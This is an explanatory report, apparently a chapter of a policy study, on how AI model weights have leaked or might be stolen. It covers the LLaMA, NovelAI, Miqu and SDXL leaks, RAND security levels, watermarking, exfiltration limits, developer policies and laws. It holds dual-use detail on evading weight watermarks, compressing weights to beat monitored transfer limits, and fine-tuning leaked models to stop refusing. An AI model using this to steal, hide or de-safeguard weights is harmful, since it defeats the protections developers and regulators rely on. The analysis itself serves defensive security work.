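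Some of what people built with LLaMA did not depend on the leak. Meta had designed its application process for institutions like Stanford. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned LLaMA into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech, but he said he had downloaded the weights legitimately. The leak mainly let many more people use and modify the models, including people who would never have applied or whom Meta would have turned down.

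### Predictions of harm and the evidence

Soon after the leak, Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more concerned about unknown abilities. He argued that each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability after it was too late to withdraw the model.

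Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta was in "the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* makes the similar point that researchers were more likely than criminals to respect Meta's licence. This is a good objection to relying on a licence once the weights are public, because the licence then mainly restricts the people who cause the least concern.

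Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one. He thought using a language model to hurt people took talent, dedication and time, which criminals tended to lack. He also described how someone might connect a model to a telephone and have it defraud elderly people all day. That example weakens his argument, since one skilled person could build such a system for many others without that skill to use.

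Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023. They feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They accepted that open models could help research and competition, but argued that developers could more easily update and control centralised ones. They asked Meta to tell them by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, how it had tracked the model's spread, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an online service instead.

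The senators' strongest criticism was that Meta should have expected the weights to spread, since so little prevented it. Their evidence of harm was much weaker. Three months after the leak, they could cite only two examples involving LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn its Alpaca demonstration after the model gave incorrect and troubling answers. The senators' examples of serious abuse involved other models, including the closed model ChatGPT.

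Later misuse is difficult to measure. If someone used LLaMA on a private computer to write a fraudulent message, nobody could tell from the message which model produced it, and criminals had other models. The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals from mid-2023, reportedly used GPT-J, a weaker model that its developers had released openly in 2021. It is therefore unclear from the public evidence whether Ladish was right about LLaMA. There is also no public evidence that the leak caused a disaster, which would have been easier to notice than an increase in spam.

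### The open release of Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, the next generation of the model, to the public. The guide in Meta's code repository, *Llama 2*, describes the models as available to individuals, researchers and businesses of all sizes. Users still had to accept a licence and request a download link, but they no longer had to be researchers, and the licence allowed many commercial uses.

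There is little evidence that the leak forced Meta to give up on gated releases. Zuckerberg had committed Meta to open research before the leak, and Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reports that the company said afterwards that it would continue. The senators noted that LeCun considered open models key to Meta's commercial success. After the leak, Meta may have decided that strict approval was pointless, and the enthusiasm for Alpaca and llama.cpp may have encouraged it to release its models more openly, but it already had reasons to do so.

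Llama 2, released in July 2023, came in a chat version with refusal training and a base version without it. Someone who wanted a model of this kind without refusals could now legally download the base version, which was newer than the leaked model, and had less reason to look for the leaked files.

### The chance that a gated release leaks

A simple calculation shows why it is risky to send weights to many people. Suppose there are $n$ recipients, each of whom leaks the weights with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks them is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one leak is

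$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each of 1,000 recipients has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. With 100 recipients, it is about 10 percent. To keep the risk below 5 percent with 1,000 recipients, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to be no more than about 1 in 20,000. These figures are illustrative. Meta's announcement did not give the number of people it expected to approve, and nobody knows how likely each of them was to leak the weights.

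The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Recipients respond to the same circumstances, such as how much the public wants the model and how severely they expect the developer to punish a leak. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions are safe and nobody would leak, or that they are bad and each recipient has a 0.2 percent chance of leaking. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of a leak is now

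$$0.5 \times \left(1 - 0.998^{1000}\right) \approx 0.43$$

If the average stays the same, shared circumstances of this kind make a leak less likely than the simple formula implies. But one approved applicant may share the files with a whole laboratory, which increases the risk because $n$ can then be much larger than the number of approvals. The risk also grows over time, because a recipient who is careful in the first month may leave the files on an insecure server in the second year.

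LLaMA provides little help in estimating $p$. People study it because it leaked, and its access restrictions failed after a remarkably short time, about a week. Meta told Vice that it had shared earlier language models in a similar way. Those models had presumably not leaked, since Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public. A developer that wants to reduce the risk can approve fewer people or, as the senators suggested, let researchers use the model on its own servers.

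### LLaMA and tamper resistance

The LLaMA leak shows that a capable model without refusals can become public within days of reaching its approved recipients. It doesn't show how attackers would choose between attacking a tamper-resistant model and downloading a leaked one, because nobody faced that choice in March 2023. Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR more than a year later.

The leaked copies of LLaMA lacked safeguards because the models Meta sent out had none. If Meta had first added a durable safeguard, the leaked files would have contained it too. A developer that plans to publish a tamper-resistant model should therefore be careful about sending an unprotected version to outside researchers, since a leak of that version would let attackers avoid the safeguard.

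LLaMA also lost much of its value quickly. The 65-billion-weight model solved 50.9 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about an eighth as many weights and which Meta released openly in April 2024, solved 74.4 percent in Qi and colleagues' tests. The tests may have differed, but an attacker in 2024 clearly had better options than the leaked files. A leaked model is most useful to an attacker while it is more capable than the models anyone can download legally.

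The lack of a visible disaster after the LLaMA leak is poor evidence about what would happen if a leading model leaked in 2026. LLaMA could help with spam and simple fraud, but it was too weak to contribute much to the biological and cyber threats that tamper-resistance researchers worry about most.

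## Leaks from NovelAI, Mistral and other developers

LLaMA leaked after Meta sent the weights to approved researchers. In other cases, an intruder stole NovelAI's image model, and a customer's employee posted a Mistral model. Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 and Llama 3.1 405B reportedly appeared online shortly before their developers planned to publish them.

### The intrusion at NovelAI

On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its subscription service for writers. Anlatan had built it by training Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, on pictures from Danbooru, a large anime image site. On 6 October, an intruder obtained NovelAI's source code, and the weights of the image model were soon circulating too.

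Little is publicly known about how the intruder got in. In *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出*, the anonymous Hugging Face user stopleakedmodel (2023) blamed unauthorised access to NovelAI's GitHub and "secondary repositories". This is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Anlatan's later complaint that someone was distributing code from one of its private repositories.

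Anlatan was still trying to remove copies eight weeks after the intrusion. On 12 November it complained to Google about people using Colab, which runs code on Google's computers, to distribute the leaked checkpoints. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* lists another complaint dated 22 November. On 30 November, Anlatan asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked software and contained part of NovelAI's server code. Anlatan wrote in the complaint, which GitHub (2022) published, that it had caught the same user distributing its model once before. The complaint also lists 23 copies of the repository made by other users. Several had "4chan" and "lowvram" in their names, and "lowvram" suggests a version for graphics cards with little memory.

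The leak probably harmed Anlatan's subscription revenue more than it harmed public safety. NovelAI was already known for producing sexual images, and users could switch off Stable Diffusion's main safeguard, which was a separate filter. Anyone who wanted an unrestricted image model could already get one before the intrusion, although the leaked model was better at anime.

### Models descended from the leaked one

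People who make image models often merge them, which means averaging the weights of two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share given to the first. Merging takes minutes and requires no training, but it usually works only if both models descended from the same model, as most anime models of the time descended from Stable Diffusion. It also changes nearly every number in the file, so a website that searches for exact copies of leaked weights will not find a merged model.

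Many users believed that Anything V3, a popular anime model, contained NovelAI's weights. This is plausible, but the evidence is poor. JosephusCheung wrote in *ACertainThing* that Anything V3 was, as far as they knew, a merge of several models, but didn't name them. In the discussion *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, one user claimed that the model infringed Anlatan's copyright and that its publisher had confessed. Other users called this spam. The first user quoted Anlatan's two complaints to Google, which concern the leaked NovelAI checkpoints and do not mention Anything V3.

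Some model makers could not list all the models that had gone into their own. When a user asked one maker whether a model was based on the leaked NovelAI model or a merge containing it, the maker replied that the leaked model was not the base but might have got in through a merge, and that they had forgotten which models they had used. Another maker described a model as based on Anything V3 with most of the NovelAI part removed, and apologised for not keeping track of the rest.

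A technical test could do better than these recollections. If a model is a merge of several descendants of Stable Diffusion, with shares $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{SD}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{SD}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{SD}}$ stands for Stable Diffusion's weights. Someone with the leaked file could calculate how it differs from Stable Diffusion and look for a share of that difference in the suspected descendant. A large share would be strong evidence. A small one would be harder to interpret, because further training blurs the result and the other ingredients may themselves contain NovelAI's weights. Nobody in these discussions offered such a comparison, so Anything V3's descent from NovelAI remains a community claim.

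### Mistral confirms Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that the model used the same prompt format as models from the French developer Mistral and scored close to GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Users wondered whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized", and whether Mistral itself had leaked the model as a publicity stunt.

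Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that the model was Mistral's. He blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the leaked version was a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. It finished the pretraining in September 2023, on the day it released Mistral 7B and about four months before the leak.

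The leaked Mistral model still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, on most measures in early tests by users, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. These tests were informal and probably overstated its performance, but they explain why people wanted the files.

Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove the leaked weights. He left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and delighted users asked for the uncompressed weights. One user objected that the others were celebrating a stolen model that Mistral might have had good reasons to hold back. Mistral earned goodwill by tolerating the leak and gave up little, because the model was old and could not have been recalled anyway.

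### What a watermark can trace

Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked. One way to mark weights is to give each customer a very slightly different copy. For customer $k$, the developer draws a secret pattern $m^{(k)}$ of plus and minus ones and shifts each weight $w_i$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction the pattern gives:

$$w_i^{(k)} = w_i + \varepsilon\, m_i^{(k)}$$

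If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts its own original weights and compares what is left with every customer's pattern:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_i^{\text{leaked}} - w_i\right) m_i^{(k)}$$

The score $S_k$, averaged over the $n$ marked weights, is close to $\varepsilon$ for the customer whose copy leaked and close to zero for everyone else. Quantising the file changes individual weights by much more than $\varepsilon$, but these errors largely cancel out in the average. If the typical rounding error is 100 times $\varepsilon$ and the developer has marked a million weights, the error in the score is about a tenth of $\varepsilon$. A model with 70 billion weights has far more than such a mark needs.

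This kind of watermark is much harder to remove than the personal download link that the LLaMA leaker left among the files, which anyone could have deleted. A leaker who obtains two customers' copies can average them, but that only halves the strength of each mark, and the developer may then be able to identify both customers. Adding enough random noise would hide the mark but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

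Tracing is of limited use, though. A watermark identifies the customer whose copy leaked, but not the employee responsible unless each employee has a separately marked copy. Mensch may have learned the source from the watermark or from the customer. Marking customers' copies also doesn't help if an intruder takes the unmarked original from the developer's servers. Most importantly, a watermark doesn't affect how the model runs, so Miqu answered questions just as well for people who had no right to it. A watermark can prevent a leak only by making recipients afraid of being caught.

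### Rebuilding a model from a compressed file

Miqu Dev posted only quantised weights, in a format meant for running the model. Most training software expects weights with more digits. Quantisation stores each weight $w$ as a small whole number $q$, and the software recovers an approximate weight $\hat{w}$ by multiplying by a step size $s$:

$$q = \text{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

The error is at most half a step. "Dequantising" a file means calculating every $\hat{w}$ and saving the results in the ordinary 16-bit format. This restores the file's original size but not the lost digits.

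A user called 152334H did this for Miqu within days. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, called the result good and expected fine-tuned versions, which did follow. The maker of one reported a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench and offered the changes for anyone to use, but noted that the model still contained the leaked weights. Compression also made the original cheap to run. One user ran short requests in under a minute on a rented server that cost $30 a month and had no graphics processor.

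Sending customers only compressed weights gives a developer little protection, because anyone who obtains the weights can still fine-tune the model, including to stop it from refusing requests.

### Leaks shortly before an open release

In late June 2023, Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, an image model that could run on a good home computer. Researchers could apply for the weights with an academic email address, and recipients had to accept the *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement*. Stability AI planned an open release for mid-July, after collecting feedback.

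The weights leaked about two weeks later, on 5 July. Aituts' *Stable Diffusion XL LEAK + Midjourney V6 coming NEXT month* puts the leak one day before the newsletter came out, and the same issue says a New York City law on hiring software took effect that day. The files took up 91.3 gigabytes and did not yet work with the most popular interface, and many users said they would rather wait for the official version. A Hugging Face staff member, multimodalart, told one uploader that Stability AI had asked for the files to be removed, and the uploader deleted them. Stability AI released version 1.0 publicly on 26 July.

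The evidence that Llama 3.1 405B leaked is weaker. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reports that Meta's largest model was "allegedly" available through Hugging Face and 4chan on 22 July 2024, the day before its release, as an almost 820-gigabyte download. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* gives the size as 763.84 gigabytes and suggests that someone had failed to make a Hugging Face page private in time. The two sizes agree if the smaller counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, as many programs do, and they are then close to the 810 gigabytes that 405 billion weights take up at two bytes each.

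The size of a download is easy to fake, and *Llama-3.1?405B参数?开源却是最好的模型?* (2024) discussed this one before its author had time to check the files. Meta does not seem to have confirmed the leak. The leak was probably genuine, but almost nobody had reason to investigate once Meta published the model the next day.

A leak before a model's planned release normally gives people the model a few days or weeks early, which can still do some harm. The AI Incident Database records a report that the first version of Stable Diffusion leaked on 4chan before its release in August 2022 and that users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. But they could have made the same images after the release, so the leak at most let the abuse start earlier.

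A leak before an open release matters more if the leaked version lacks a safeguard that the released version has. For example, a developer might send partners a model for testing, then spend a month making its refusals resistant to tampering before publishing it. If a partner's copy leaks, attackers permanently have a model of nearly the same ability without the resistant safeguard. A leak would also matter more if testing had led the developer to cancel the release.

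The leaked early copy of Llama 3.1 offered no way around a safeguard that the official release imposed. Meta published the base model, *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024), alongside the refusal-trained version. According to The Decoder's *Meta takes on OpenAI's GPT-4o with Llama 3 405B*, Meta's new safety tools included Llama Guard 3, which checks requests and answers, but anyone running the released weights could leave it out.

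### Reported leaks in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent cases are a leak of Anthropic's source code and an alleged theft of its models, but neither was a leak of weights. In March 2026, Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. The code shows how Anthropic directs its models when they write software, but it does not contain the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that Anthropic had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. A programmer also used AI tools to rewrite the code in other languages. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026) lists the leak beside the alleged "model theft", which was distillation.

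The unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview still had access when Fortune (2026) reported on them in April, but they are not known to have had a copy of the weights either. The supposed Numbat checkpoint was probably fake. Less publicised leaks may have occurred in these years.

### Comparing the cases

| Model | Route | Time from first sharing to leak | Safeguards in the copy | Developer's response | Could the developer withdraw it? |
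|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | Intruder, apparently through private code repositories | Never shared; three days after the image service opened | None known in the weights | Complaints to Google, Hugging Face and GitHub | No; copies kept reappearing |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Probably an approved applicant, by torrent | About a week | None | Takedown requests | No |
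| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, July 2023 | Probably an approved researcher | About two weeks | None known in the weights | Takedown request, then open release as planned | Only from some pages |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Employee of an early-access customer | Unknown; at most about four months | Watermark; extent of refusal training unclear | Confirmed it and left it online | Did not try |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (unconfirmed) | Possibly a page left public by mistake | Unknown; one day before open release | Unclear which version leaked | Open release as planned | Unlikely; pointless after a day |

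At least three of the five leaks probably came from people who had permission to hold the weights, so gated releases and early access deserve as much attention as break-ins. Once the weights were public, complaints led to the removal of convenient downloads, but there is no sign that they stopped the weights from circulating. None of the leaked copies is known to have had a durable safeguard, so these cases don't show how well one would survive a leak.

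None of the leaked models was a leading developer's best closed model. Two were about to become public anyway, Miqu was an old model, and Anlatan had built NovelAI's on an open one. The best closed models may be better protected, but thefts of them may also be less likely to become public. A hobbyist who posts weights on 4chan wants other people to use them, whereas a government or rival company that steals a valuable checkpoint has good reason to keep the theft secret.

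The table therefore cannot show how common each route is. The fraction of successful intrusions that become public is unknown, but if it were only a tenth, the single intrusion in the table would represent about ten, and intrusions would be more common than leaks by approved recipients. The table also leaves out every gated release that did not leak, so it cannot be used to estimate how risky sharing weights is.

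## How hard it is to steal an unreleased checkpoint

An attacker who wants a leading developer's best closed model without its external safeguards would have to steal the weights, which the developer has probably never sent to anyone. How hard that is depends on who the attacker is, how well the developer guards the file, and how large the file is.

### Five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is now a common reference for many developers and researchers. Drawing on consultations with 31 experts, it sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by the "operational capacity" behind a single attempt at theft. For each class it defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should probably stop such an attempt.

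| Class | Rough upper limit for one operation | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; skilled groups on low-priority targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but existing access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
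| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Insiders are in the same class as criminal groups because stopping either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ. A senior researcher with no hacking skills may be more dangerous than ten professional hackers who start without inside access.

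These sums are large compared with the cost of tampering. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attack on their filtered models took about 17 hours on two processors, which many hobbyists could afford to rent. An OC5 operation could cost more than training a leading model, so it would make sense only for a state that couldn't train one itself or that wanted a particular developer's model. But a state would pay much less than the full budget for one more theft, because intelligence services build tools and access over decades and reuse them.

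Nevo and colleagues identified 38 routes to the weights in nine groups, including software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, physical entry, and the bribery or extortion of staff. They estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an ordinary technology company with only basic protection. Bribery, for example, had at most a 20 percent chance of success for the two weakest classes, but 60 to 80 percent for the third, OC3. Recovering a model through its public interface had at most a 20 percent chance for the first three classes, which is consistent with how little of a model Carlini and colleagues recovered that way.

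Nevo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so these figures are not the chance of losing the weights. A leading AI developer should also have better protection than the company they imagined.

But each figure covers only one attempt. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, against targets of all kinds. Suppose one of them directs 20 at AI developers, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of obtaining a complete set of weights. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why a developer that usually stops such operations may still lose its weights.

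### What the security levels require

SL1 consists mostly of commercial security products, access controls and sensible passwords. At SL2, the developer applies good industry practice thoroughly. It keeps all copies of the weights encrypted on monitored servers and has outsiders review its defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues consider one of the biggest risks at that level.

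SL3 adds protection against insiders. The developer lets fewer people use the weights and has them work through software that makes copying difficult. The developer also needs two independent layers of defence, on the assumption that some attackers will get through the first.

SL4 requires four layers and no longer relies on ordinary software for the most important protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the servers, and confidential computing keeps data protected even while the processor is working on it. SL5 requires eight layers. Except when the model is serving users, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world.

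RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Off-the-shelf products could not protect a company's internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. The company would probably also need help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that a developer cannot secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and no public test has shown that a company at SL4 can keep out an intelligence agency.

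RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to correct formatting, add acknowledgements and extend an appendix. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps the levels for weights and adds a parallel set for the techniques developers use to build models. It treats weights as easier to protect than techniques. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, whereas its techniques are spread across documents, conversations and employees' memories.

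Unreleased checkpoints are harder to keep in one place than a finished model because training produces many of them, and researchers retrain them, test them and make variants, including test models with reduced refusals. Each copy is another target, so the difficulty of the theft depends on the least protected one. Nevo and colleagues estimate that an OC4 attacker would have a more than 80 percent chance of being able to exploit a poorly protected extra copy at the ordinary technology company they consider.

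### Why the size of the weights helps the defender

A thief who breaks in over a network still has to get the file out. Stolen passwords or a secret report may take up a few megabytes and leave in seconds. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which is 2,000 gigabytes. If the developer limits how much data can leave its servers each day, the minimum transfer time is

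$$T = \frac{S}{c\,B}$$

Here $S$ is the size of the weights, $B$ is the amount of outgoing data permitted per day, and $c$ is the factor by which the thief can compress the file. At 10 gigabytes a day, a 2-terabyte model takes 200 days to copy out uncompressed, or 20 days if the thief can compress it tenfold.

Under the same limit, copying out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take 81 days. The limit would be almost useless for an image model like NovelAI's, since such models took up only a few gigabytes. Limits on outgoing data therefore help most with the largest models, which are usually also the most worth stealing.

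A longer transfer gives the developer more time to notice. If it has a constant chance $p$ of discovering the theft each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability

$$(1-p)^T$$

With a 1 percent chance of discovery per day, a thief who needs 200 days has about a 13 percent chance of finishing, compared with about 82 percent for one who needs 20 days. Compression therefore greatly improves the thief's chances, even though the developer's monitoring is no worse.

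*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers could compress a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, cutting the transfer from months to days, but it demonstrates the 16-fold result on a model with only 1.5 billion weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a server's output against what the model should have produced could increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model through that server from about one day to more than 200.

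If both results held for the same large model, the defender would gain slightly more than the attacker. In the 2-terabyte example, 100-fold compression would cut the transfer from 200 days to 2, and a 200-fold slowdown would then lengthen it to 400. But both results come from much smaller models, and developers would benefit from the checks only after installing them.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought they would do little except obstruct legitimate work. Those in favor have a good case when a service produces only text. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or 5,000 words, which take up about 30 kilobytes. A million users would then need 30 gigabytes a day. Images, speech and video need far more, so a limit that suits a text service may be impossible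 for a company that also generates video.

An unreleased checkpoint has no public users, so the developer can set a much lower limit on outgoing network traffic. If 5,000 employees each received ten pages a day, the total would be 150 megabytes a day, and 2 terabytes would take about 36 years to transfer at that rate. Even with 100-fold compression, the transfer would take more than four months. The real limit would have to be looser, because researchers also move code and test results, and AI agents can produce far more text than anyone reads. A traffic limit also doesn't stop an insider from carrying a storage device out of the building, so RAND's SL4 bans devices near the servers that hold the weights.

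### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is a low standard for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because it isn't designed to stop insiders or organised criminals.

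Anthropic defined its own standard, ASL-3, and applied it in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect against theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not by the most capable states or what Anthropic called sophisticated insiders. It is close to SL3 but leaves out some of the insiders SL3 is meant to stop. Anthropic also said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights.

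When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change weakens the consequence Anthropic had set for itself if its security fell behind, though it does not mean that Anthropic protects its weights less well.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models rated "High" in a dangerous capability. It lists measures such as layered defences, restricted access and audits, but does not specify a RAND security level or a class of attacker. The measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3. Since meeting SL3 depends on how well a company carries out those measures, outsiders cannot tell from the list whether OpenAI meets it.

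None of the three companies promised in these documents to protect its current models from a top-priority operation by a leading state, and by RAND's assessment none could have kept such a promise. The companies also largely judge for themselves whether they have met their standards. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues listed several urgent measures, including gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. They thought developers could adopt most of these measures within about a year, and that leading companies had not yet fully done so.

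### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and the equipment that holds them. Companies may sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, and the list must include outsiders who don't work for a state as well as insiders. That implies SL3, although the Code does not require companies to use RAND's levels.

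The Code exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense in terms of capability, since a thief gains little from a weaker model. The duty to protect an older checkpoint can therefore lapse as open-weight models improve.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, by insiders as well as outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could in principle comply by describing SL2 measures and carrying them out.

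New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It also requires a published framework without specifying a RAND level, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Neither California nor the EU guarantees that the public will hear about a theft of model weights. Under California's SB 53, developers must report a theft as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, but a thief who quietly keeps a copy may cause neither. The European Code is stricter on this point and expects signatories to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about them. Those reports go to the authorities, who need not publish them. Companies may have other duties to disclose a theft, for example to investors.

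### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

The clearest proven case of an insider taking AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that prosecutors accused him in 2024 of uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. When Google questioned him about some of the uploads in December 2023, he said he only wanted evidence of his work. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

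The charges concerned the design of Google's data centres, not model weights, but the case shows that an employee could copy sensitive files for months even at a company with a large security team. Weights would have been harder to take in the same way, because a leading model takes up far more space than 500 documents.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, on 30 September OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI alleges that Alfozan put it there about two days earlier. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that a camera installed after the discovery recorded him checking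 behind the television.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but this was an early finding, and the FBI was still investigating. His lawyer, quoted in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, called the allegations out of character and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only with violating a recording law. They had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. Court filings do allege frequent contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company.

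A hidden microphone cannot copy a model, though it might pick up information that helps a later thief, such as who has access to the weights. It is better suited to stealing the ideas and plans that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider harder to protect. If the allegations are true, the case shows that someone with a grudge, a sponsor or an ambition can get a job at a leading developer, but it is much weaker evidence that such a person could steal a checkpoint.

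Developers know about the risk. OpenAI's training sessions include a scenario in which a spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground and befriends an employee there, and Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. The companies have also hired thousands of people very quickly. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insider threats, told Mint that employers tend to check people's identities and then trust what they do. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his point fits the Ding case, in which a real employee misused legitimate access.

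### Internal access and break-ins

According to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in autumn 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI said some employees had complained about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three of them also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the isolated environments in which researchers tested new models.

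These accounts are anonymous, and some describe past practice. OpenAI said it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, that the main store does not contain the weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the anonymous sources said a senior executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. The complaints and the company's reply can both be true, because loose access to code could help an attacker learn how OpenAI's systems work without giving them a model.

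Outsiders have entered OpenAI's internal systems at least twice. In 2023, a hacker took details about GPT-4 from the company's internal messages. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to all staff. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Through those accounts, they reached some internal systems, including the main code repository, and they reported the problem to OpenAI. There is no public sign that the hacker or the researchers reached model weights.

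Anthropic had a similar experience in October. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that people at Cathedral, a security start-up, tried for a few days to break in and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic said that the agents did not reach source code or weights, that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done.

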